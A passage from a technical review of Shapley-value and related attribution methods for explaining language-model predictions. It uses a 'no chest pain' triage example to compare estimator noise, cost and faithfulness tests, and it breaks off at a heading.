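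According to SHAP's documentation, evaluating the full tree takes a number of model calls quadratic in the number of tokens. For a balanced tree over 400 tokens, this comes to more than 100,000 calls, well above the number needed for 100 random orders. The explainer saves work by stopping early. In its source code, SHAP's *_partition.py*, the default limit is 500 calls, and the program uses them first on the branches where the score changes most. When the calls run out, the program passes any credit still assigned to whole groups down to the tokens inside them.

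If the program spread 500 calls evenly over a 400-token note, it would get down to blocks of roughly 12 to 25 tokens. SHAP's *Partition explainer*, an older tutorial, argues that giving credit to a contiguous chunk as a whole makes sense for text. It does for a short phrase, but a block of 25 tokens might contain both "denies fever" and "productive cough", and a single shade would hide that the two findings push the model's output in opposite directions.

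### How much the estimates vary between runs

The best evidence on noise in text heat maps comes from an older classifier. In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) explained a BERT model's labels for 500 restaurant and business reviews. They repeated each explanation with five random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random draws. The model, text and removal method stayed the same, so any difference between runs was estimation noise.

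| Method | Rank correlation between runs | Tokens shared by two top-five lists | Seconds per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 coalitions | 0.04 | 0.43 | 1.9 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 coalitions | 0.16 | 1.09 | 3.5 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 coalitions | 0.37 | 2.45 | 33.4 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 coalitions | 0.63 | 3.73 | 123.3 |
| Permutation sampling, 25 orders | 0.84 | 3.41 | 183.7 |

Earlier studies typically used 25, 200 or 2,000 coalitions. With 200, two runs on the same review agreed on only about one of the five most important tokens. Permutation sampling with 25 orders looks much better, but it takes many more model calls than 25 coalitions do, because each order needs one call for every token in the review. It was also the slowest method in the comparison.

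The rank correlation probably somewhat overstates the problem a reader would see, because it counts every swap among words that are all nearly colourless. The overlap between the top five words avoids this weakness and is still low. Yang and colleagues also show that a common error measure can hide the problem. The mean squared difference between runs with 25 coalitions was 0.00 to two decimal places, although the rankings were almost unrelated.

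Results were only a little better on a second task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, with a correlation of 0.24 at 200 coalitions and 0.52 at 2,000. On both tasks, agreement fell as texts got longer, and the decline was already clear at 20 tokens. Yang and colleagues suggest that a few words or short phrases often decide a label, so an estimate is poor until the sample includes enough coalitions with those phrases intact. A few words or phrases often decide the label of a clinical note too, and notes are usually longer than the texts in these tasks.

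The exact numbers come from one model and one software package, Captum, but anyone can run the same test by computing a heat map twice with different random seeds. If the darkest words change, the map needs more model calls before anyone interprets it.

### Training a second model to predict the attributions

Amortized estimation spreads the computation over many texts. It carefully computes attributions for a large set of examples once, trains a second model to predict them, and then explains each new text with a single run of the second model.

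Yang and colleagues trained their version on reviews for which they had estimated Shapley values from 25 random token orders each. The second model was also a BERT, with a layer on top that outputs one number per token. It took less than 50 milliseconds per review, compared with 3.5 seconds for KernelSHAP with 200 coalitions. Its token rankings had a correlation of 0.61 with those from the 25 orders, while KernelSHAP reached 0.24 with 200 coalitions, 0.51 with 2,000 and 0.70 with 8,000. On the sentence-comparison task, its correlation was only 0.42, compared with 0.60 for KernelSHAP with 2,000 coalitions.

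Sampling just three random orders per review gave a correlation of 0.60, almost the same as the trained model's. Yang and colleagues found that about 5,000 explained reviews were enough for training, but at 184 seconds each, those take roughly 255 hours to compute on one graphics processor, and every new classifier needs its own set. Amortization is therefore worthwhile for a system that explains many similar texts, such as one hospital's triage notes.

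The second model always returns the same map for the same text, which Yang and colleagues count as a stability advantage. But when they retrained it on the same data with a different seed, the rankings from the two versions had a correlation of only 0.76, a disagreement that a user with one version never sees. Rare words are another risk, since the second model has few examples to learn their effect from. As a remedy, Yang and colleagues start from the predicted values and add a few random orders of the actual text. Two orders raised the correlation on reviews from 0.61 to 0.64, and five raised it to 0.71, though five orders without any trained model already gave 0.69.

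A current example is Seq2SHAP, the explainer for questions about images in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*. It takes the large model's middle-layer activations as input, rather than only the words, and is trained on KernelSHAP estimates to predict one attribution per word or image region. An explanation takes two runs of the large model and 0.13 seconds, compared with 1,500 runs and 23.4 seconds for the KernelSHAP reference, a 187-fold speedup.

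Seq2SHAP's correlation with that reference is 0.989 on one benchmark and 0.991 on the other, but these figures aren't directly comparable with the results for Yang and colleagues' model. They compare a single summary score per question, which measures how far the model relied on the text instead of the image. The score averages the attributions over all the words and over all the image regions, so errors on individual tokens can cancel. KernelSHAP with only 200 coalitions reached 0.994 on the first benchmark by this measure, though Yang and colleagues found that 200 coalitions gave nearly useless word rankings for reviews. The correlations therefore don't establish that Seq2SHAP's heat maps are accurate, though they may well be. Seq2SHAP also needs access to the model's internals, so it can't be used with models that return only text.

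### Long documents and written answers

Evaluating each coalition takes more computation when the model writes an answer, because it has to generate the answer token by token instead of returning one score. *TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) combines two shortcuts for questions that a model answers from ten retrieved documents, which together contain thousands of tokens.

The first shortcut is to work hierarchically. The program estimates attributions for whole documents and keeps those that score above a threshold, then does the same for the sentences in those documents, and finally for the words in the important sentences. The second shortcut is speculative decoding, which helps because removing a few words often leaves the answer unchanged. The program stores the answers it has already seen and checks in one step whether the model would produce one of them again. It generates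 a new answer in the ordinary way only if none matches, so speculative decoding doesn't change the result.

Ordinary permutation sampling with 100 random orders took 20.3 hours to explain one answer from T5-XXL, the larger of two Google models. The hierarchy cut this to 1.96 hours, and speculative decoding then cut it to 1.10 hours. For the smaller T5-large, the time fell from 12.3 hours to 49 minutes and then to 10 minutes. With ten orders, an explanation for T5-XXL took about five minutes.

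Because there is no fixed list of possible answers, Enouen and colleagues also designed TextGenSHAP to treat each token as a voter for answers and count only increases in an answer's probability. In the chest-pain example, "no" never raises the probability of a cardiac cause, so it would get zero for that answer instead of a negative value, and its effect would appear as support for another answer. The scores for one answer therefore no longer add up to the difference between the full text and the baseline.

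*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* uses a similar coarse-to-fine search in a method called MExGen. A grammar parser divides the text into sentences, phrases and words. MExGen scores the sentences, splits the few with the highest scores into smaller units, and scores the mixture again. It keeps the number of model calls proportional to the number of units by using one of three cheap methods:

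- leave-one-out;
- C-LIME, a regression similar to KernelSHAP's, with about five or ten coalitions per unit and only a few units missing from each;
- L-SHAP, which computes Shapley-style averages within a small neighbourhood around each unit.

Only L-SHAP has a direct connection to Shapley values, and it is an approximation that ignores distant context.

To compare methods, the MExGen team removed the highest-ranked units, up to 20% of the text, and measured how far the model's output moved. All three versions of MExGen beat SHAP's partition explainer on seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset, although the partition explainer had at least as many model calls. When Llama 3 answered questions about a paragraph, the score was 57.0 for L-SHAP, 56.4 for C-LIME, 54.9 for leave-one-out and 38.5 for the partition explainer. Leave-one-out came close to the best method nearly everywhere,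 partly because the test, like leave-one-out, removes a few units from an otherwise complete text. This gives it an advantage over methods that average over nearly empty texts.

In the same test, MExGen did better than asking the model to rank the parts of its own input. The gap was wide for Granite 3.3, a small IBM model, and narrower for the much larger DeepSeek-V3. On news articles, DeepSeek-V3's own ranking scored 13.5, the same as leave-one-out. In a survey, 88 machine-learning practitioners at a technology company judged C-LIME to explain summaries better than L-SHAP, although the two had scored about the same in the deletion test. As the MExGen team says, the survey measured how convincing the maps looked.

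Coarse-to-fine search can miss the words that matter most to a doctor. In the worked example, the phrase "no chest pain" scores only +0.05 because the effects of its words nearly cancel. In a longer note, a unit with such a small score would probably fall below the threshold, and the heat map would not show the large negative value of "no". MExGen's rule refines only the units with the highest scores, so a sentence that strongly lowers the model's output also keeps a single shade unless the user chooses to split it.

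### TokenSHAP and the Banzhaf value

*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) applies random sampling to chat models that return only text. It deletes tokens from a prompt, has the model answer the shortened prompt, and scores each new answer by its similarity to the original answer. It measures similarity from word counts, giving extra weight to rare words.

The first version of their paper, from July 2024, states the estimate as

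$$\hat\phi_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bigl[v(S_m \cup \{i\}) - v(S_m)\bigr]$$

To draw each $S_m$, the program picks a size between 0 and $n-1$ at random, then a random subset of that size that excludes token $i$. Every coalition size is equally likely, as in the Shapley formula, so Horovicz and Goldshmidt are right to call the estimator unbiased.

Algorithm 1 in the same paper instead draws one set of subsets for all tokens. For each token, it takes the average score of the subsets that contain the token and subtracts the average score of those that don't. The version published in November 2024 replaced the formula with this subtraction but still called the result a Shapley value.

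Subtracting averages is not wrong in itself. The result depends on how the program draws the subsets. If every subset is equally likely, half of them contain token $i$, and each of these has exactly one partner that differs only in lacking $i$. The expected difference is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[v(S) \mid i \in S] - \mathbb{E}[v(S) \mid i \notin S] = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

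This is the Banzhaf value, another measure of a player's influence from game theory. *Exact power indices for plurality-voting ensembles* (2026) describes it as the average effect of joining a random group that includes each other player with probability 1/2. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) points out that different regression weights lead to different well-known values, including the Banzhaf value. KernelSHAP's regression would return the Banzhaf value if it weighted all coalitions equally and dropped its two constraints.

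For "no chest pain", the four changes for "no" are 0, 0, −0.10 and −0.65, so its Banzhaf value is their average, −0.1875. The Banzhaf values for "chest" and "pain" are +0.1625 and +0.2125. All three values add up to 0.1875, not 0.05, so efficiency fails. The darkest word also changes, from "no" in blue with Shapley values to "pain" in red with Banzhaf values.

Shapley and Banzhaf values differ because they weight coalition sizes differently. *Dimensions of Power* (2026) illustrates this with a three-player game in which the first player to arrive adds 3, the second adds 2 and the third adds 1. Shapley weights count all three positions equally, so the first arrival matters most, whereas Banzhaf weights count the middle position twice as much as each of the others, so the second matters most. For a 400-token note, about 95% of the Banzhaf weight falls on coalitions of roughly 180 to 220 tokens,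 so a Banzhaf heat map mainly shows how the model responds to notes with about half their tokens missing.

That may be an acceptable thing to measure. Enouen and colleagues tested both values, under their own names, for re-ranking retrieved documents. On one dataset, Shapley-style weights scored 88.53 and Banzhaf weights 88.56, against 84.23 for the original ranking. But users who rely on TokenSHAP's name will expect its attributions to have properties they lack, including the sum that Shapley values guarantee.

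TokenSHAP departs from uniform sampling in one way, because it always includes the $n$ subsets that lack exactly one token. In the published algorithm these may be the only ones. Line 7 sets the number of subsets to the smaller of $n$ and a chosen share of all subsets, so there is never room for a random one. Write $s_i$ for the score of the prompt without token $i$, and $\bar s$ for the average of these scores. The subtraction then gives

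$$\hat\phi_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}s_j - s_i = \frac{n}{n-1}\,(\bar s - s_i)$$

Leave-one-out gives $v(N) - s_i$. Its values and this formula's both fall as $s_i$ rises, so the two methods always rank the tokens in the same order, but the colours can differ. For "no chest pain", leave-one-out gives −0.65, −0.05 and −0.05, while this formula gives −0.60, +0.30 and +0.30. This formula's values always add up to zero, so unless they are all zero, some words are red and others blue, even if deleting any single word would move the score in the same direction.

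The limit in line 7 is probably a misprint. The July version doesn't have it, and one of the experiments varies the share of subsets, which would have no effect under the printed rule. But without the limit, sampling a fixed share of subsets quickly becomes impractical as prompts get longer. Ten percent of all subsets of a 20-token prompt would require more than 100,000 answers.

That experiment compared estimates at different sampling shares with "true" Shapley values from a full calculation. Horovicz and Goldshmidt concluded that including the one-token omissions makes small samples more reliable. If the full calculation used the same subtraction, the reference values were essentially Banzhaf values too, and the agreement shows only that the program's estimates converge on the result of its own full calculation.

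In their other experiment, Horovicz and Goldshmidt inserted random words into prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions, and checked whether each method gave the inserted words less importance than the original ones. They say that TokenSHAP "significantly excelled". Its average difference was 0.033, compared with 0.019 for a Llama 3 model that they prompted to rate the words and 0.017 for random scores.

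The random scores make this hard to accept. They contain no information about which words were inserted, so their expected difference is zero, and the observed 0.017 must come from chance or some detail of the scoring. TokenSHAP's lead over them is no larger, at 0.016. The paper reports neither the number of prompts nor a margin of error, and it doesn't test leave-one-out, the obvious alternative that needs little computation. The test also assumes that the model ignores the inserted words. If one did change the answer, an accurate method would give it a high score, which would worsen the method's result. The abstract also mentions better alignment with human judgements, but neither experiment involved human judges.

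Muszyński, Pozorski and Ganzha (2026) extend TokenSHAP to models that process text and speech together. Their software, *mllm-shap*, offers five estimators, and they report that one is more accurate than plain random sampling. The software also groups the many short audio tokens by speech sound, which leaves 10 to 50 times fewer units to remove.

*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) is a different method with a similar name. It is designed to find the words in a source document that support a particular word in an answer, such as a date or a drug's side effect. It stores every word of the document with an embedding of the text before it. For each word of the answer, it finds the stored words whose preceding text is most similar to the text before the answer word, and these nearest neighbours vote on what the next word should be. A stored word's Shapley value is its contribution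 to a correct vote.

Because the voting rule is simple, a program can compute these values exactly, without sampling and without running the language model on incomplete texts. Xiao and colleagues report that their method is 11 to 23% more accurate than earlier methods at finding the supporting words. It may be more useful than a TokenSHAP map to a doctor who wants to check a claim against the patient's record. But the values explain the vote of the nearest neighbours, and the language model could have produced the same word for another reason.

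## How can the faithfulness of a heat map be tested?

A heat map can misdescribe the model even when enough model calls have made it repeatable. Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. Researchers can't read that process directly from a large neural network, so they test faithfulness indirectly. Some remove the words that a map marks as important and check how the output changes. Others train a model to depend on a word they choose and check whether the map marks that word as important.

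### Why human approval doesn't count

Jacovi and Goldberg reject the easier test of asking doctors whether a map looks right, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. They also reject comparing the map with words that experts have highlighted, because experts mark what a model ought to use, and explanations matter most when the model used something else.

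A heat map that helps users make better decisions isn't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the model when the map looks sensible, and their decisions would improve, even though every highlight is arbitrary.

Real results also show that a heat map can match human highlights better than another yet be less faithful. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) collected seven text tasks with human highlights and used them to test methods including LIME, a relative of KernelSHAP that fits a similar regression with different weights. On film reviews, a model's attention weights, which control how much it draws on each token internally, matched the human highlights better than LIME did (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is a perfect match).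 But removing LIME's top words lowered the model's confidence by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.129 for attention.

Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation to fail some strict test, because an explanation simpler than the model must lose information. They therefore ask for degrees of faithfulness. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) offers a definition that allows this, with two conditions:

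- Agreement: the attributions predict, within a chosen tolerance, how the output changes when somebody edits the input in specified ways.
- Validity: the model's training covered inputs edited in those ways.

Under this definition, a map is faithful only for a particular set of edits. A map that predicts the effect of deleting one word very well could still predict the effect of deleting half the note very badly.

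### Deletion curves, comprehensiveness and sufficiency

A deletion test removes tokens in order of importance and records the model's output after each step. Plotting those outputs gives a deletion curve, which should fall early if the ranking is good. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) summarises it as the average drop. In the version that Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, use,

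$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\bigl[f(x) - f(x \setminus r_{1:k})\bigr]$$

Here $f$ is the probability of the class that the model predicted for the full text $x$, and $r_{1:k}$ are the $k$ highest-ranked tokens. DeYoung and colleagues' two measures look at a chosen share of the text:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r_{1:k}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r_{1:k})$$

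Comprehensiveness is the drop after removing the top tokens, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop after keeping only those tokens, so lower is better. DeYoung and colleagues average each measure over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens, or 4 to 200 tokens in a 400-token note. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) applies the same measures to LIME and KernelSHAP, averaging over three random seeds because both methods vary between runs.

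For "no chest pain", the model's prediction is "not cardiac", with a probability of 0.85. The Shapley values for that class are the earlier ones with their signs reversed: +0.233 for "no", −0.117 for "chest" and −0.167 for "pain". Removing the words in that order gives:

| Words left | Probability of "not cardiac" | Drop from 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| chest pain | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| pain | 0.70 | 0.15 |
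| none | 0.90 | −0.05 |

The AOPC is 0.25, the highest of the six possible orders. The comprehensiveness of the top word is 0.65, which is also very good. Its sufficiency of −0.05 looks excellent too, because "no" alone scores 0.90, but so does a blank note. Sufficiency is a weak test when the model's answer for a note is also its default answer, which will be the case for most notes if the disease is rare.

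The score also depends on whether the tester ranks words by signed value or by darkness alone. If the tester removes the darkest word first, whatever its colour, the Shapley order is "no", "pain", "chest", and the AOPC is 0.217. In a map of Banzhaf values, "pain" is darkest, and the AOPC is only 0.017. With signed values, both methods rank the words identically and have an AOPC of 0.25. AOPC uses only the order of the words, so it can't check whether the attributions add up correctly.

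AOPC scores from different models aren't comparable. Edin and colleagues show this with two linear models, whose correct attributions are their coefficients. The model with coefficients of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 scores 0.75 with the correct ranking, while the model with 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 scores 0.90. Both rankings are correct, but the second model depends mostly on one feature, so its output falls faster as features are removed. Among real classifiers of short reviews, the best achievable score averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another.

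Their remedy is to find the lowest and highest scores that any removal order could achieve for a text, and report where the explanation falls between them:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}{\text{AOPC}_{\max} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

Across twelve models, this often changed which model seemed to have the more faithful explanations. It rarely changed how the attribution methods ranked within one model, so it is usually unnecessary when comparing methods.

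### Broken text and circular tests

Deletion tests have the same problem with unnatural text as the Shapley calculation. Edin and colleagues probably had this problem with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. It has no mask token, so they replaced words with its end-of-text marker. The scores were then similar whether they removed the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked words first. They suspect that a few end-of-text markers in mid-sentence disrupted the model regardless of which words they replaced.

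The other weakness would remain even if the model handled fragments perfectly. As in the MExGen comparison, a deletion test favours attribution methods defined by similar deletions. The effect is easiest to see with infidelity, a measure that checks the size of attributions as well as their order. It removes a random set of tokens $R$ and compares the actual change with the sum of the attributions:

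$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_R\Bigl[\Bigl(\sum_{i \in R}\phi_i - \bigl[v(N) - v(N \setminus R)\bigr]\Bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Lower is better. These are the average squared errors for "no chest pain", using the scores in the original table:

| Words removed | Leave-one-out | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.000 | 0.083 |
| Two | 0.249 | 0.019 |
| All three | 0.640 | 0.000 |

Leave-one-out scores exactly match the change in the model's output when a test removes one word, because that is what they measure. Shapley values exactly match the change when the test removes every word, because they add up to that total change (a property called efficiency). They are also much more accurate than leave-one-out when the test removes two words. Both methods describe the same model correctly, and which one scores better depends on how many words the tester removes.

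Edin and colleagues mention a related criticism, that a deletion test is itself a kind of attribution method and may only measure how similar other methods are to it. For example, their search for the highest possible AOPC returns a ranking of the words, and a heat map showing that ranking would get a perfect score.

### Planting a shortcut

One way around this is to build a model whose most important words are known in advance. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, did so for text classifiers:

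1. Add new tokens to the vocabulary and choose a rule that links them to the labels.
2. Insert the tokens into copies of real examples, set the labels by the rule, and add these copies to the training data.
3. Train one model on the mixed data and a control model on the original data.
4. Test both on examples whose labels follow the rule. The first model should score close to 100%, and the control should do no better than chance.
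5. Check whether each attribution method ranks the planted tokens at the top.

Step 4 is what makes the answer known, and TokenSHAP's inserted-word test has no equivalent.

Bastings and colleagues used three rules. In the simplest, a single token determines the label. In the second, that token counts only if another special token is present. In the third, the order of two tokens determines the label. They applied each rule to two sets of film reviews and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, using BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network. In step 4, the models were at least 99.7% accurate, compared with 50% for the controls, so they passed.

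Most of the methods they tested use gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in a token's embedding. A gradient is a vector, so the user has to turn it into a single number, for example by taking its length or the mean of its entries. Gradient × input multiplies it by the embedding itself. Integrated gradients averages gradients along a path from a baseline to the real input. The table gives the share of top places that went to planted tokens, as a range over the nine combinations of rule and dataset:

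| Method and setting | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.34–0.46 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
| Integrated gradients, mask or "unknown word" baseline | 0.47–0.99 | 0.71–1.00 |
| Integrated gradients, padding baseline | 0.14–0.79 | 0.67–1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 incomplete texts | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |

For BERT, the length of the gradient found almost all the planted tokens, but using the gradient's mean instead made the method perform very badly. Gradient length was also mediocre on most of the LSTM tasks. Success with one planted token did not reliably predict success with two. On the LSTM, gradient × input found every single-token shortcut, but it found only 35% of the planted tokens in long film reviews when the rule needed a second token.

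Bastings and colleagues didn't test a SHAP method. The closest method they tested was LIME, and its results depended on choices that a KernelSHAP user also has to make. For the single-token rule in toxic comments, LIME's score with BERT rose from 0.67 to 0.98 when it used 1,000 incomplete texts instead of 100. For the two-token rule in short film reviews, replacing words with a mask token instead of an "unknown word" token lowered the score from 0.88 to 0.62.

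A planted shortcut is easy to find because it determines the label by itself, which no real word in a clinical note does. The test also checks only the one or two highest-ranked words, so a method could pass even if its colours for all the other words were meaningless.

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) extends planted rules to Shapley values for language models that return probabilities for a fixed list of answers without writing any text. These probabilities are often above 0.95, where log-odds show a word's effect more clearly. In such cases, KernelSHAP recovered "either word is enough" rules more reliably when computed on log-odds than on probabilities. Using log-odds gave worse results on "both words are needed" rules and no consistent benefit on natural text. The right scale therefore depends on the rule the model has learned, which the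 user of a heat map doesn't know.

### Rewriting the important words

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh instead avoid broken text by training a second language model, the editor, to fill gaps in a text so that it fits a given label. An attribution method ranks the tokens, and the editor rewrites the top 10% to fit the classifier's second most likely label. If the classifier's answer doesn't change, the editor rewrites the top 20%, and so on up to 50%. A better ranking should change the answer with fewer rewritten tokens.

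The table shows the average percentage of tokens masked for rewriting, where lower is better. It covers the two versions of Gemma described earlier and one of the three editors. Texts whose label never changed count as 50%.

| Method | Fine-tuned: short reviews | Fine-tuned: long reviews | Fine-tuned: news | Instruction: short reviews | Instruction: long reviews | Instruction: news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
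| Gradient, length | 33.4 | 31.0 | 42.6 | 41.5 | 42.3 | 46.6 |
| Gradient × input | 40.5 | 36.1 | 43.1 | 42.9 | 41.2 | 45.8 |
| Leave-one-out | 35.5 | 32.7 | 42.0 | 40.8 | 43.1 | 45.0 |
| KernelSHAP | 44.1 | 44.0 | 44.0 | 43.6 | 43.7 | 46.1 |
| Random ranking | 44.6 | 43.8 | 44.0 | 44.8 | 45.4 | 44.9 |

On the fine-tuned model, KernelSHAP was no better than a random ranking, while gradients and leave-one-out did clearly better on both sets of reviews. On the instruction-following model every method was weak, and on news none consistently beat chance. (With the largest editor, KernelSHAP did have the best news score, 37.2 against 39.2 for random.)

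This is the worst result for a Shapley method in any of these comparisons, but it may reflect the estimates more than Shapley values themselves. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used KernelSHAP from Captum, the package whose estimates varied so much between runs in Yang and colleagues' test. They also ran integrated gradients with only five steps, and it too was near chance.

The editor may change the label by exploiting a quirk of the classifier, in which case a low percentage is not evidence of a good ranking. Even so, the results support using natural replacements for chat models. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh ranked the attribution methods using each of their three editors and four cruder replacements, such as deletion and mask tokens. For the fine-tuned model, all seven produced similar rankings. For the instruction-following model, only the editors agreed with one another, so a deletion test on a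 chat model could favour almost any method, depending on how the test removes words.

### Do Shapley methods come out ahead?

Shapley-value methods don't consistently rank first, and their position changes with the test. In Delaunay's audit, KernelSHAP and LIME clearly beat leave-one-out on comprehensiveness, sufficiency and the deletion curve, the reverse of Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's result. Delaunay's KernelSHAP used up to 512 coalitions per text, which makes it exact for texts of up to nine words. It also removed words by deleting them by default, so the explanations and the tests could share the same kind of broken text. In the MExGen comparison, L-SHAP finished only slightly ahead of leave-one-out.

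Shilpika and colleagues compared their own probability-based score with five other methods on infidelity, normalised AOPC, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. One of the five was Gradient SHAP, which approximates Shapley values by averaging gradients between a baseline and the input. The others were gradient × input, LIME, occlusion (another name for leave-one-out) and ReAgent, which replaces tokens with plausible alternatives. They report that their score was better than the others or close to them in most cases, and they don't single out Gradient SHAP as a leader. The comparison covers only seven prompts and six models, the largest of which has 1.7 billion parameters. That is too little to rank methods that score so closely, and it provides almost no evidence about the models now in wide use.

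Edin and colleagues compared eight methods and singled out DecompX, which traces each token's contribution through the layers of the network, as the best on longer reviews. They also tested KernelSHAP but did not single it out. On a sentence-comparison task, LIME and integrated gradients seemed to do better than DecompX, so the ranking changed with the task even though the measure was the same.

Which method looks most faithful can also depend on the measure. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, examined softer tests that blank out each token at random, with a probability based on its attribution. They found that a method that gives higher attribution scores overall keeps more of the text and can look better for that reason alone. After they adjusted the scores so that every method kept the same expected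 share of tokens, their own gradient-based method did well on the comprehensiveness version of the test for Llama and Mistral models, but no method dominated on the sufficiency version.

Another kind of test changes the model's internal features. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found moderate agreement between SHAP and these interventions on which features mattered, but not on the direction of their effects.

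## What is lost when each token gets a single number?

Even exact Shapley values can describe a model poorly, because averaging over all orders merges effects that a reader would want to keep separate, as in the triage note "no chest pain".

### The interactions behind "no chest pain"

Any value function can be split into joint effects, one for each set of tokens. A set's joint effect is the part of its score that its smaller subsets don't account for:

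$$m(T) = v(T) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{\varnothing \neq R \subsetneq T} m(R)$$

"Chest" alone raises the score by 0.10 and "pain" alone raises it by 0.20. Together they raise it by 0.70, from 0.10 to 0.80, so the remaining 0.40 comes from their interaction. "No" has no effect alone or with "chest", but it lowers the score by 0.10 when added to "pain". When all three words are present, their three-way interaction lowers the score by a further 0.55, to 0.15.

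The Shapley value divides each joint effect equally among the words involved, $\phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} m(T)/|T|$:

| Set of words | Joint effect | Share of "no" | Share of "chest" | Share of "pain" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chest | +0.10 | | +0.10 | |
| pain | +0.20 | | | +0.20 |
| chest, pain | +0.40 | | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| no, pain | −0.10 | −0.05 | | −0.05 |
| no, chest, pain | −0.55 | −0.183 | −0.183 | −0.183 |
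| Total | +0.05 | −0.233 | +0.117 | +0.167 |

Adding "no" to "chest pain" lowers the model's score by 0.65, the sum of the two negative rows. The Shapley value for "no" accounts for only 0.233 of that drop. The other 0.417, nearly two thirds, lowers the values for "chest" and "pain", which would otherwise be +0.30 and +0.40. The negation therefore appears on the map mostly as a paler red on the two symptom words. A reader can't tell whether a word is pale red because it is weak evidence or because the note negates strong evidence.

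### Why language models are rarely additive

Giving each token a single score would lose nothing if the words in a note never interacted. The model would then be additive, meaning its output would be a constant plus a fixed amount for each token. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) argue in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* that transformers, the type of network behind BERT and most chat models, can't be additive.

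The proof uses texts that repeat one word, such as "perfect" and "perfect perfect". In each layer, a transformer's attention mechanism takes a weighted average over the tokens, with weights that add up to 1. Averaging identical tokens gives the same result however many there are, so the output for twenty copies equals the output for one. An additive model would have to add the score for "perfect" twenty times. The only additive functions that avoid this contradiction are constants and functions that depend on the first token alone. The result holds for any number of layers and attention heads, and for models that read in both directions or only from left to right.

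The proof leaves out positional embeddings, which real models use to encode each token's position. With them, a model could in principle count the copies. Leemann and colleagues argue, but don't prove, that it would then have to undo the averaging for an astronomical number of possible texts, which a network of realistic size couldn't learn. The proof also assumes a text made up entirely of copies, but BERT normally puts a special marker at the start. Each added copy draws attention away from the marker, so the average does change with length.

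Leemann and colleagues generated texts from ten words with known additive scores and trained unmodified BERT, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and GPT-2 models on them. When the input was "perfect" repeated many times, the transformers' output was almost the same regardless of the number of copies, while simple fully connected networks learned the additive rule well. KernelSHAP should have assigned 1.5 to each "perfect", but for BERT and GPT-2 it assigned too much in short texts and too little in long ones, as expected when a nearly constant total is shared among more copies. Long runs of a single word were very rare in the training texts, so part of the failure may come from unfamiliar input.

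The theorem matters less for heat maps than its title suggests. It rules out a transformer that is additive on every possible text, but a heat map only needs the model to be roughly additive on versions of one note with tokens removed. Even rough additivity can fail. For "chest pain" without the "no", the Shapley values predicted less than half of the model's score.

### Two scores per token

Leemann and colleagues propose giving each token two scores, in a method called SLALOM (Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model). It approximates the model's log-odds by

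$$F(t) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, v(t_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s(t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(t_j)}}$$

The value $v$ is the log-odds a token would produce if it were the whole text. The importance $s$ determines how much weight the token gets relative to the others. Suppose "fever" has a value of +1, while "denies" has a value of −2 and enough importance to get three times the weight. "Denies fever" then scores 0.75 × (−2) + 0.25 × 1 = −1.25. Displaying both scores could show that "fever" is evidence for the illness but "denies" outweighs it. In one film review explained this way, "the" has a positive value but so little importance that other words easily outweigh it.

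But SLALOM can't represent every interaction. Its output is a weighted average, so a text can never score higher than its highest-scoring word. "Chest pain" scores 0.80 while its words score 0.20 and 0.30 alone, and SLALOM can't reproduce those scores with any choice of values and importances. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that SLALOM doesn't cover the meaning of phrases.

SLALOM predicted how the output would change when up to ten tokens were removed from a text, with about 70% less squared error than the next-best method. This version of SLALOM was fitted to texts with a few random tokens missing, which gave it an advantage in a similar test. In a test that used only each method's ranking of the tokens, SLALOM and SHAP tied with average scores of 0.032. SLALOM's second number for each token thus helped predict how much the output would change, but it didn't find more influential words.

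### SPEX: searching for the interactions directly

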